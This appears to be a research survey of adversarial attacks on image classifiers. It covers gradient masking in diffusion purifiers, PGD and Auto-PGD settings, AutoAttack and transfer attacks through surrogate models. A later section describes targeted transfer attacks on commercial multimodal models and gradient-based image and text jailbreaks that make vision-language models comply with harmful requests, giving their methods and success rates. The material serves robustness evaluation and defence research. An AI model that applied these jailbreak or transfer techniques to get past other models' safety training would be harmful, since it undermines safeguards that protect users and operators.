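A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. Diffusion purification uses such a model to defend an ordinary classifier. It adds noise to an incoming image, which is meant to drown out any adversarial change, then removes the noise and passes the cleaned image to the classifier. DiffPure, an early version, had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 in its original test, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced this to 46.88% with a stronger attack.

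The gradient is hard to compute because the purifier runs a large network dozens of times. *ADBM* (2024) explains that storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory. Early attacks therefore used approximations, but an attacker can get the full gradient by recomputing those results during the backward pass.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors even in programs meant to compute these gradients exactly. In some, rounding probably made the backward pass evaluate the purifier at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. An earlier study had measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 62.11%. With correct gradients and the same scoring method, it fell to 48.05%.

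Measured robustness also depends on how repeated purifications are scored. Each purification is random, so an attacker who can resubmit an image needs only one failure. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had argued in *DiffHammer* that tests with a single purification understate this risk. Kassis and colleagues found a robust accuracy of 17.19% when they counted an image as broken if any of ten purifications led to a wrong label, and 39.45% when the defence took a majority vote of the ten. The first standard is severe because if each purification fails 15% of the time, an attacker with ten tries succeeds 80% of the time.

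The majority vote shows the gradients' contribution more clearly. Under that rule, DiffPure kept 72.27% robust accuracy against an attack that used $g(x) = x$ as its stand-in, 33 points more than against the attack with full gradients. Nearly half of DiffPure's apparent robustness to the first attack therefore came from the poor stand-in.

MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the cleaning. Differentiating through the guidance requires second derivatives, which common software leaves out by default. Its claimed robust accuracy was 92.67%, but when Kassis and colleagues included the missing terms, they measured 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 purifications, and 2.73% when a single failure among the 128 counted as a successful attack.

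Purifiers seem to rely more on randomness than on removing adversarial changes. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that purifiers could not remove these changes when the attacker knew the random choices in advance. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also reports that purification rarely restores the original image.

Randomness gives the majority vote some protection within the usual budget. Kassis and colleagues overcame it with smooth changes spread across neighbouring pixels, which reduced robust accuracy to between 0% and 3.13%. But they limited those changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of $\ell_\infty$, so the figures aren't comparable with the others. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard purifiers scored 0.0% under this attack and that its own purifier was substantially more robust, but earlier purifiers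 also did well until someone wrote a better attack for them.

### What the attacker still has to pay for

Getting round a masked gradient can take much more computation than an ordinary attack. The strongest attack on the multi-resolution ensemble used up to 40,000 gradients per image (up to 400 steps with up to 100 gradients each), compared with 20 for a typical PGD attack. At a hundredth of a second per gradient, that still takes less than seven minutes. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a successful attack on a purifier with nine diffusion steps that used two A100s, which are powerful data-centre chips, for two days. That much computing is expensive for a hobbyist but not for a company or a well-funded criminal group.

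The analyst's time is the scarcer resource, because the analyst has to work out which part of the defence stops the attack and find a loss that gradient descent can optimise. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues call the choice of loss the key component of such an attack. The loss also has to be consistent, meaning that a higher value brings the attacker closer to success. Otherwise, even a perfect optimiser can fail.

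One of their thirteen cases is *The Odds are Odd*, a defence that adds noise to an image and rejects it if the classifier's scores change unusually. Standard attacks failed because they produced images that were either more or less sensitive to noise than normal ones. The researchers had to think of a different objective, but the computation was then routine. They chose an ordinary image from another class and changed the input until its scores matched that image's scores. This reduced accuracy to 17%, and averaging over the noise reduced it to 0%.

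An analyst has to do this work only once per defence, because the same code works on every image and anyone can reuse it. But the defender can make small changes that stop the published attack without removing any adversarial examples. Carlini compares this to replacing a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places with one that shifts it by 14. Hiding the gradient can therefore delay attackers and stop those who only run standard tools, but it gives little protection against someone willing to study the defence.

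Better tools may shorten the delay. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate this kind of attack. AutoAttack's creators had tested it on four of the same defences, and it only partly broke two that the custom attacks broke completely. Since then, language models have begun to do some of the analyst's work. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others in which the best AI agent broke 75% of defences written as simplified exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. A stronger model broke 54% and 21% respectively. Those models are more than a year old, so current ones would probably break more.

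## How many steps and restarts, and what step sizes, does a reliable attack need?

An attacker with a usable gradient usually follows it with PGD. Each step computes

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t))\big).$$

The step moves every number in the image by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any number that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value or has left the range from 0 to 1.

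The attacker chooses a starting point, a step size, a number of steps, a loss function, a stopping rule and a number of restarts. The simplest starting point is the original image, but PGD from there gives the same result every time, so restarts are useless. Starting from a random point within the budget makes restarts worthwhile, and it also helps against networks trained on single-step attacks.

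An attack can stop as soon as the label is wrong, but the standard PGD programs in three popular libraries run every step without checking, according to Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. Many programs also return the last image even if an earlier one was better, as Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench*.

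### Steps that are too small or too large

PGD can move a pixel value by at most $n\alpha$ in $n$ steps. Reaching the edge of the budget from the original image therefore requires $n\alpha$ to be at least $\epsilon$. A random start may need $n\alpha$ to be as large as $2\epsilon$, because the best value can be on the far side of the allowed range.

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) describe a test that broke this rule. They attacked a small network that detects malicious internet traffic, using ten budgets from 0 to 0.3 (in standard deviations of each input feature). Their PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by only 0.1, too little to reach the edge for six of the ten budgets. The network's accuracy, averaged over the budgets, was 76.1% under this attack and 71.3% under FGSM, which moves to the edge in one step. With steps of 0.02, PGD still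 fell short of the edge for the largest budgets, and accuracy was 72.4%. With steps of 0.05, PGD beat FGSM, lowering accuracy to 67.9%. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute PGD's weaker result with small steps to clipping at small budgets, but their explanation treats ten steps of 0.01 as adding up to 0.3 instead of 0.1.

Steps that are too large make the attack oscillate. Ordinary gradient ascent slows down near a peak because the gradient shrinks, but PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so its steps stay the same size. Suppose the budget is 8 levels of an 8-bit image, and the loss is highest when one pixel is 3 levels above its original value. With a step of 2 levels, the change to that pixel goes from 0 to 2, 4, 2, 4 and so on, staying one level away from the peak. With a step of 16 levels, it jumps to the limit of 8, then to −8, then back to 8, missing the peak by 5 or 11 levels.

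A common compromise is $\alpha = \epsilon/4$, which reaches the edge in four steps and can cross the whole allowed range in eight.

### How many steps a success takes

When an attack works, it usually needs few steps. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image network, with each pixel's change limited to $\epsilon = 4/255$ and a step size of $\epsilon/4$. The median number of steps needed was three. Three steps can change a pixel by at most 3/255, so the attack succeeded on at least half of the images without reaching the limit.

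Attacks on robust networks fail on more images, but the successful ones are almost as quick. Across twelve robust models, the median successful attack took two or three steps, and the mean was between three and eight. But a few images take thousands of steps, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Evaluators have therefore often followed a recommendation to run at least 1,000 steps on every image where the attack has not yet succeeded.

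Doldo and colleagues found a way to skip many of those steps. With a fixed step size, no momentum and no randomness, the next image depends only on the current one, so if PGD returns to an earlier image, it will repeat the same loop forever. Every image in the loop has already failed to fool the network, so the remaining steps are useless. The program stores a short code, or hash, for each change it tries and stops when one recurs. Many of the loops consist of two images at the edge of the budget, where PGD is apparently stepping toward a peak outside it.

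This gives exactly the same robust accuracy as running all 1,000 steps. It cut the number of steps by 90% to 96% on eight of the twelve models and by 42% and 46% on two others. On the last two it saved less than 2%, because PGD rarely fell into a loop.

Some networks look robust against a short attack but fail against a longer one. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 pretrained image networks, each with a simple classifier trained on top. After ten PGD steps, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 still scored the correct label above its original closest rival on 60.1% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. After 200 steps, this fell to 8.4%. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 percentage points between ten and 200 steps, while another transformer, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2.

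The budget may be part of the reason. It was a Euclidean length of 0.25, or about a sixth of one 8-bit level per colour value when spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph. An attacker probably has to find a nearly optimal change at that size, whereas a rough one is enough at 4/255. Four adversarially trained networks lost no further accuracy at the same budget when the attack went from 10 to 200 steps.

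A network was more likely to collapse later if ten steps got much farther than one step, relative to what the slope at the original image predicted (the rank correlation was 0.81). The share of images that survived ten steps did not predict which networks would collapse (the rank correlation was −0.006). Using the first measure could save an evaluator a lot of computation, since the longer attack took 41 GPU-hours for the whole set of networks and the shorter one about 2.

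### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD adjusts the step size automatically, so the user sets only the number of steps. Croce and Hein designed it to explore the whole allowed region with large steps and then search around the best point with smaller ones (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020).

The first step has size $2\epsilon$, enough to cross the whole region. Later steps use momentum, adding three quarters of the new gradient step to one quarter of the previous move before clipping the result.

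At certain checkpoints, the program decides whether to halve the step size. It does so if either of these is true:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

Whenever it halves the step size, it also goes back to the image with the highest loss so far.

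The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is shorter than the one before by 3% of the total steps, down to a minimum of 6%. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the program halves the step size at each of the first seven checkpoints, it falls from $2\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/64$.

### Do adaptive steps beat fixed ones?

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD on 43 models, using the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions had masked gradients, and a very large fixed step worked best on them. The average difference was small, with robust accuracy at 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that most often did best.

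Doldo and colleagues compared fixed-step PGD with Auto-PGD on seven models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Fixed-step PGD was the stronger attack on four of them, where it gave a robust accuracy 7 to 11 points lower than Auto-PGD did. On the other three, the two attacks were within 1.3 points of each other.

One of those seven models appears in both papers, but its Auto-PGD results conflict. Doldo and colleagues measured 69.35% under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under fixed-step PGD, while Croce and Hein measured 61.74% with a single 100-step run of Auto-PGD. Doldo and colleagues used more steps and several restarts, which should only have lowered the figure, so their Auto-PGD runs probably had a problem with the settings or the software. If Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD figure is used instead, the two attacks are about 0.3 points apart.

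Such problems are common. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary steps. They scored each implementation by how close it came to the smallest successful change any attack found for each image. An implementation that always matched this minimum would score 100%.

The same attack could score very differently from one library to another. For example, two versions of Auto-PGD scored 97% and 39.1% on ImageNet with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, and the most visible difference between them was their loss function.

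None of the top-ranked attacks in AttackBench used a fixed step size, but their advantage was modest. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the two best attacks were versions of Auto-PGD, which scored 97.6% and 97.5%, while PGD with fixed steps and no random start scored 94.6%. On ImageNet, the same fixed-step attack scored 98%, ordinary Auto-PGD scored 97%, and a version of Auto-PGD that aims at particular wrong labels scored 99.2%.

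Refining the search further also brings small gains. Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, changed the search direction and the timing of the checkpoints. With the same margin-based loss, their attack and Auto-PGD differed by less than one point on each of 30 robust models. Adaptive steps seem worth having mainly because they work without tuning, whereas a badly chosen fixed step can ruin a test.

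### The choice of loss

An attacker can maximise the cross-entropy loss perfectly and still miss an adversarial example. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, but misclassification depends on whether some other label has a higher one. Consider two images within the budget, for a network with ten labels:

- On the first, the correct label has a probability of 11% and each of the others has just under 10%. The loss is 2.21, but the network is still right.
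- On the second, the correct label has 49% and one wrong label has 51%. The loss is only 0.71, but the network is wrong.

An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first image. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* to argue for a different objective. For each wrong label $j$, the attacker maximises the margin $s_j - s_y$, the score of that label minus the score of the correct one. A positive margin means the network is wrong. An attacker who could find the true maximum for every wrong label would find an adversarial example whenever one existed. Gradient steps don't guarantee the true maximum, but with this objective they at least push towards misclassification.

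Croce and Hein use a variant called the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{s_y - \max_{j \neq y} s_j}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}},$$

where $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Because of the division, a defender can't weaken the attack by multiplying all the scores by a large number.

Across the 43 models, changing the loss mattered more than changing the step sizes. The table shows average robust accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

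| Loss | Fixed steps of $\epsilon/4$, with momentum | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Switching from fixed steps to Auto-PGD lowered the average by 1 to 2 points, while switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses lowered it by about 4 to 5.5. Several of these models had masked gradients, so the choice of loss probably mattered more than it would on ordinary networks.

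### AutoAttack and BETA

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a version of DLR aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn, with 100 steps each.
3. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to each of those nine labels, again with 100 steps each.
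4. Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image that survives everything has gone through 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries.

The four attacks have different weaknesses. Against a defence by Xiao and others, FAB failed on every image, but Square Attack alone reduced robust accuracy to 20.44%, and the four together reduced it to 18.50%. Against a defence by Pang and others, robust accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0% under the targeted version.

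For all but one of 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 of them the difference was more than 10 points. Croce and Hein nevertheless present it as a minimal test for new defences and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

BETA, the attack that Robey and colleagues built on the margin, takes 30 steps towards each wrong label from a single starting point, or 270 steps in all on CIFAR-10. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy was only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack, which needs much more computation.

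Robey and colleagues emphasise that BETA uses an off-the-shelf optimiser without special rules for step sizes. But targeted Auto-PGD did equally well with the same 30 steps per label, so the gain over ordinary PGD seems to come from trying every wrong label with a suitable loss. All nine models were adversarially trained networks with usable gradients, so the result doesn't show that 270 steps would be enough against a defence that masks gradients.

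### What restarts add

Restarts help only if different starting points lead to different outcomes. If 5% of starting points lead to an adversarial example, an attack with one start succeeds 5% of the time, with five starts 23% of the time, and with a hundred starts 99.4% of the time. If every start reaches nearly the same maximum loss, as Mądry and colleagues found for their networks, more restarts add very little.

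Doldo and colleagues tested this by jumping to a new random point whenever PGD entered a loop, for up to 500 steps in total. Compared with stopping at the first loop, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points on seven models, and not at all on two of them.

Many more restarts can make up for a less efficient attack. Croce and Hein mention an evaluation by Qin and others that used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 steps for each image that resisted. It measured a robust accuracy of 52.81%, while AutoAttack measured 52.84% for the same model with far less computation.

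Restarts can weaken an attack when the number of steps is limited. One library's version of Auto-PGD used five starting points by default, while the original used one. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the sum of the changes rather than the largest change, the library's version scored about 26% on AttackBench, compared with 90.9% for the original. Cinà and colleagues blame the restarts, which used up the 2,000 passes before the attack could try smaller limits.

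### One success or no successes

An attacker who needs an adversarial example uses far less computation than an evaluator who wants evidence that none exists, even when both run the same program. In one test by Doldo and colleagues, ConvNeXt-L, a robust ImageNet network, classified about 38,700 photographs correctly. PGD then fooled it on about 9,700 of them, using roughly 36,000 steps in total, but used 29 million steps on the photographs where it failed. Cycle detection reduced the 29 million to 2.7 million, still about 75 times what the successes took.

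An attacker who can use any photograph can give up on each one after ten steps. If nearly all the successes come that early, this takes about 34 steps per success, including the steps spent on failures. An attacker who needs one particular photograph may not succeed that quickly, but 1,000 steps on a single image is still a small computation.

An evaluator also has to try many kinds of attack. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026) propose a network with random internal states and report a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10. They tested it with a version of AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients at each step. They also ran PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, using five restarts and averaging five gradients per step, for a total of 4,500 gradients on an image that survives every run. Then they tried Square Attack and adversarial examples made on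 another network.

Even then, the evaluator learns only that these attacks failed. Evaluators commonly check whether the loss has stopped rising, as it did within 20 steps in the clothing-image tests in Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026). But the loss can level off before the attack has found the maximum. Croce and Hein saw fixed-step PGD level off at lower losses than Auto-PGD reached.

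More restarts can't prove that a model is robust. After 100 failures from random starting points, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the attack would succeed from fewer than about 3% of starting points. A different loss or search method might succeed from every starting point.

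## How well do attacks computed on one model work on another?

The attacks described so far need either the target's weights or its answers to many queries. An attacker who has neither can compute an adversarial example on a different model, the surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it fools the target too. This takes three steps:

1. **Get a surrogate.** The attacker downloads a model that does the same task as the target, or trains one on similar data.
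2. **Attack the surrogate.** The attacker has its weights, so any white-box method will do, such as PGD.
3. **Submit the result.** The attacker sends the changed image to the target.

An attacker who has a surrogate does no more computation than in a white-box attack, and the target runs one forward pass on the finished image. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider this the most realistic kind of attack. Keeping the target's weights secret and limiting queries do not stop an attacker who sends a single image.

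Training a surrogate could take far more computation than the attack, but the attacker often doesn't need to train one. Fenaux and colleagues assembled 190 image classifiers from public collections, 92 of them with built-in defences.

Szegedy and colleagues had noticed by 2013 that adversarial examples can transfer from one model to another. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues showed that an attacker can train a substitute for a model they can't inspect, using that model's outputs as labels. In 2017, Liu and colleagues found that targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, rarely transferred when computed on a single model, but transferred more often when computed on several models at once.

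### One surrogate or a pool of them

How often an attack transfers depends heavily on the surrogate. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 networks to tell real faces from faked ones, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on general photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of forgeries. For each detector, they changed 2,000 fake images by up to 8/255 to make it accept them as real, then tested the changed images on all the other detectors.

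One study used a version of AutoAttack and a margin-based attack that averages over small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and noise. Both succeeded almost every time on the detector they were computed on, but on a different detector the average success rate was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the margin attack.

Detectors were easier to fool when they were similar to the model the attack was computed on. The table shows how many percentage points each shared feature added to the attack's success rate, with the other measured features held fixed.

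| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | Margin attack |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Set of training forgeries | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| General type only (convolutional network or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Many companies build on the same public pretrained networks, so an attacker may share the target's pretraining without knowing anything else about it.

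Mamede and colleagues also found that, on average, 96.4% of images had at least one adversarial version that fooled the target, counting both attacks and all of the other 59 detectors as surrogates. The average was still 64.5% after they excluded surrogates that had the target's architecture or whose training data included all of the target's forgeries.

These figures are upper bounds for an attacker who can send each image only once, because the attacker wouldn't know in advance which of the 118 versions to choose. An attacker who could submit all 118 and see which one got through would reach 96.4%. Some attacks that use no surrogate need fewer queries than that, but here the attacker can prepare every version beforehand.

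The detectors were also fairly weak, and better ones might be harder to fool. On a mixture of forgeries, they rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image 75% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

A very simple surrogate is sometimes enough to produce attacks that transfer. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) attacked language models that read a written summary of a network connection and label it as normal or as a type of attack. The attacker could change only features that the sender controls, such as the number of packets sent. The main surrogate was XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees. Trees have no useful gradient, so Li estimated one by finite differences, which took 300 to 560 surrogate evaluations per example and no queries to the target.

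Across eight combinations of dataset and language model, the average success rate was 50.1% with XGBoost, 49.6% with a small neural network and 50.5% with logistic regression, the simplest of the three. The differences were sometimes large against individual models. XGBoost reached 59.4% and logistic regression 40.4% against one model, but logistic regression did better than XGBoost against another.

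The size of the change also made surprisingly little difference. On one dataset, raising the limit on each feature's change from 1% to 50% of its range raised the success rate only from 71% to 76%. The language models may react to almost any change in many feature values at once, in which case the choice of surrogate would hardly matter. It did matter for a small neural network trained on the same data, which XGBoost's examples fooled only 1% to 6% of the time on four datasets and 22% on the fifth. Li attributes this to the mismatch between trees and neural networks, not to any special robustness in the network.

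### Surrogates trained to resist attack

An attacker can also choose a surrogate that is itself hard to fool. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four small architectures as surrogates. The targets were eight larger architectures, also in both versions. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet photographs changed by up to 16/255, so lower accuracy means better transfer.

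| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks computed on the adversarially trained surrogates worked better against both kinds of target. The figures don't show which kind is easier to fool, because they include mistakes the networks would have made on unchanged photographs.

Fenaux and colleagues got a different result for undefended targets. They ran nine attacks with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, undefended surrogates raised the error rate of undefended targets by an average of 71 percentage points, while defended surrogates raised it by only 15 to 22. Against defended targets, defended surrogates added 7 to 9 points, compared with 2.5 for undefended surrogates. An attacker therefore does best when the surrogate and target are either both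 defended or both undefended.

The larger budget may explain why Awad and colleagues found that defended surrogates worked better even against ordinary networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports a similar pattern. At 16/255, PGD examples from an adversarially trained transformer fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for examples from an ordinary ResNet-50. At 4/255, examples from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary version only 5.6% of the time. Both the surrogate and the budget changed between these tests, so the evidence that budget matters is only suggestive. Awad and colleagues also used a single attack and matched pairs of architectures, whereas Fenaux and colleagues used many attacks and whatever defended models were publicly available.

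The most robust surrogate is not necessarily the best one. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under white-box AutoAttack, took one from each tenth of the ranking and used each to attack the others. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success was between −0.5 and 0.5, and they concluded that robustness was not a significant factor. With only ten surrogates, the test could have missed a moderate relationship. The result is compatible with that of Awad and colleagues, who compared defended surrogates with undefended ones rather than with each other.

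If an attack works better when the attacker's model matches the target, a defender might want to hide whether the target has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues calculated that choosing secretly and at random between a defended and an undefended model would improve accuracy by at most 1.04 percentage points. In 7 of 18 cases, the benefit was zero.

Defences that clean an image before classifying it, called purifiers, also share weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* describes an attack computed through one fast diffusion purifier, using 40 steps, a budget of 4/255 and 2.3 minutes per image. It succeeded against eight other purifiers between 58% and 96% of the time. But every purifier fed the same classifier, and the attacker had a copy of it, so a fully secret system would probably be harder to fool. The choice of surrogate mattered here too, as attacks computed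 through simple blurring filters fooled the diffusion purifier DiffPure less than 8% of the time.

### Smaller budgets and chosen labels

Many tests of transfer allow large perturbations, up to 16/255, and count any wrong label as a success. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that such tests overstate transfer, because a change that large may damage the image enough to make any network misclassify it. The table shows how often examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks. OPS, which computes gradients on transformed copies of the image, was the best of the seven attacks tested.

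| Goal | Budget | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong label | 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| One chosen label | 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| One chosen label | 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

OPS succeeded at least 95% of the time on the ResNet-50 itself in all four settings, so the low figures reflect poor transfer rather than a failure to find adversarial examples.

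PGD had the same budget and rarely transferred, so damage to the image can't fully explain the high figure. OPS must have found changes that are unusually harmful to other networks, which may or may not exploit a weakness those networks share. Still, the results show that a transfer rate means little without the attack's budget and goal.

Attacks transfer even less often to a robust target. When the target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and the surrogate was an ordinary one, none of the seven attacks succeeded more than 2.2% of the time at 4/255. PGD examples transferred between different adversarially trained networks 5.8% of the time on average. Even with full access to those networks, PGD succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time.

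Average success rates can also mislead if they include the surrogates, the models used to compute the attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports an average of 66.8% across 13 targets for a basic attack computed on four networks at once. Those four networks are among the targets, and the attack fooled them more than 99% of the time. The average for the other nine is 52.2%, with results ranging from 20.6% for a system protected by DiffPure to 93.8% for one with an older purifier.

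### Commercial models that describe images

Targeted attacks now transfer well to commercial language models that accept images. In these systems, an encoder turns each image into numbers for the language model to use. The attacker chooses an ordinary photograph and a second image with different content, then changes the photograph until several public encoders turn both images into nearly the same numbers.

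*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, August 2026) tested five commercial models this way on 1,000 pairs of images, with a budget of 16/255. Each model described both images in a pair, and another language model rated how similar the descriptions were. The attack succeeded if the score was at least 0.5. It succeeded on 55.7% to 61.4% of pairs for three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

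This standard is looser than producing one exact label out of a thousand. A score of 0.5 means roughly that the two descriptions share a main subject, and the average score was 0.54. Even so, the attacker had no access to these models beyond sending each finished image once.

The attack used five surrogates and 300 steps, and each step used five versions of the image that differed in brightness and colour balance. That comes to about 7,500 forward and backward passes per image, which is far more than an ordinary white-box attack needs but still a small computation.

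In an earlier test, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) found that an attack worked much better with several surrogates. With one surrogate, it succeeded 6% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 23% on Claude Opus 4.6. With three, the rates were 44.5% and 76.8%. Letting the models reason before answering hardly protected them. The rate on Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 74.0%, and the rate on GPT-5.4 rose slightly.

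The design of the attack mattered even more. Jia and colleagues tested several attacks on six slightly older commercial models, using the same surrogates, budget and number of steps for each. The COA attack succeeded 0.1% of the time, two others succeeded 34.8% and 58.9% of the time, and their own attack succeeded 75.0% of the time. Testing only with COA would have made these models look almost immune.

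Simple image processing offered limited protection. On a smaller set of 100 pairs, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time, and JPEG compression reduced this to 80.3%. A learned purifier, the most effective of the six defences tested, reduced it to 58.7%.

### Image jailbreaks

Image jailbreaks, which are images that make a model comply with harmful requests, transfer much less well between models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models that take both images and text. Gradient descent produced a working jailbreak for every model they attacked in fewer than 500 steps, and attacking eight models at once took about as many. But these images had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model.

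The exceptions were nearly identical models. When two models started from the same weights and one trained on some additional data, a jailbreak made on the first raised the harmfulness score of the second from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself. A jailbreak made on an ensemble of eight close relatives of the target brought the score near its maximum, but an attacker would rarely have such an ensemble for a secret commercial model. Small differences in training could also prevent transfer, as when the same ensemble failed against a relative trained in two stages instead of one.

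Text attacks transferred better between the same kinds of models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) computed a string of characters on two models at a time and added it to harmful requests sent to 14 others. The success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, and was often higher when the target used the same language model as one of those two. Gupta and colleagues suggest that image attacks fail to transfer because each model represents images differently internally.

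This is consistent with the results on image descriptions, because those attacks only have to change what a model reports about an image, while a jailbreak also has to overcome the model's safety training. Schaeffer and colleagues stressed that they had not ruled out transferable image jailbreaks, and later work has had some success. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), jailbreaks computed on one open model worked 17% to 35% of the time on three older commercial models, with a large budget of 32/255.

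## Why do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

An attack that fools one vulnerable model won't necessarily fool another. One gradient step can fool a network with random weights, but the same step works no better than random noise on a second, independent random network, because the two networks' weights are unrelated. Trained models must therefore get their shared weaknesses from something they have in common, most obviously the data. Researchers disagree about what models learn from the data that leads them to make the same mistakes.

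### Aligned gradients

Goodfellow and colleagues offered the first explanation of transfer, based on their linear argument. The input gradient of a linear model is proportional to its weights, so two models that learn similar weights are vulnerable to similar changes to their inputs.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned this idea into a formula. Let $g_s$ be the surrogate's input gradient and $g_t$ the target's. An attacker who may change the image by a Euclidean length of $\epsilon$ moves it along $g_s$. If the target's loss is nearly linear over that distance, it rises by

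$$\epsilon\, \frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|} = \epsilon\, \|g_t\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack would raise the loss by $\epsilon \|g_t\|$, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers.

Suppose the target's gradient has length 2 and the budget is 0.5. A white-box attack then raises the loss by 1. If the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.3, the transferred attack raises the loss by 0.3, and the attacker needs a budget of 1.67 to raise it by 1. Unrelated gradients with 3,072 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.018, so the attacker would need a budget of about 28 for the same increase.

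With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. If all entries of the target's gradient have the same size and the surrogate's signs match the target's on 60% of them, the transferred attack has 60% − 40% = 20% of the white-box effect.

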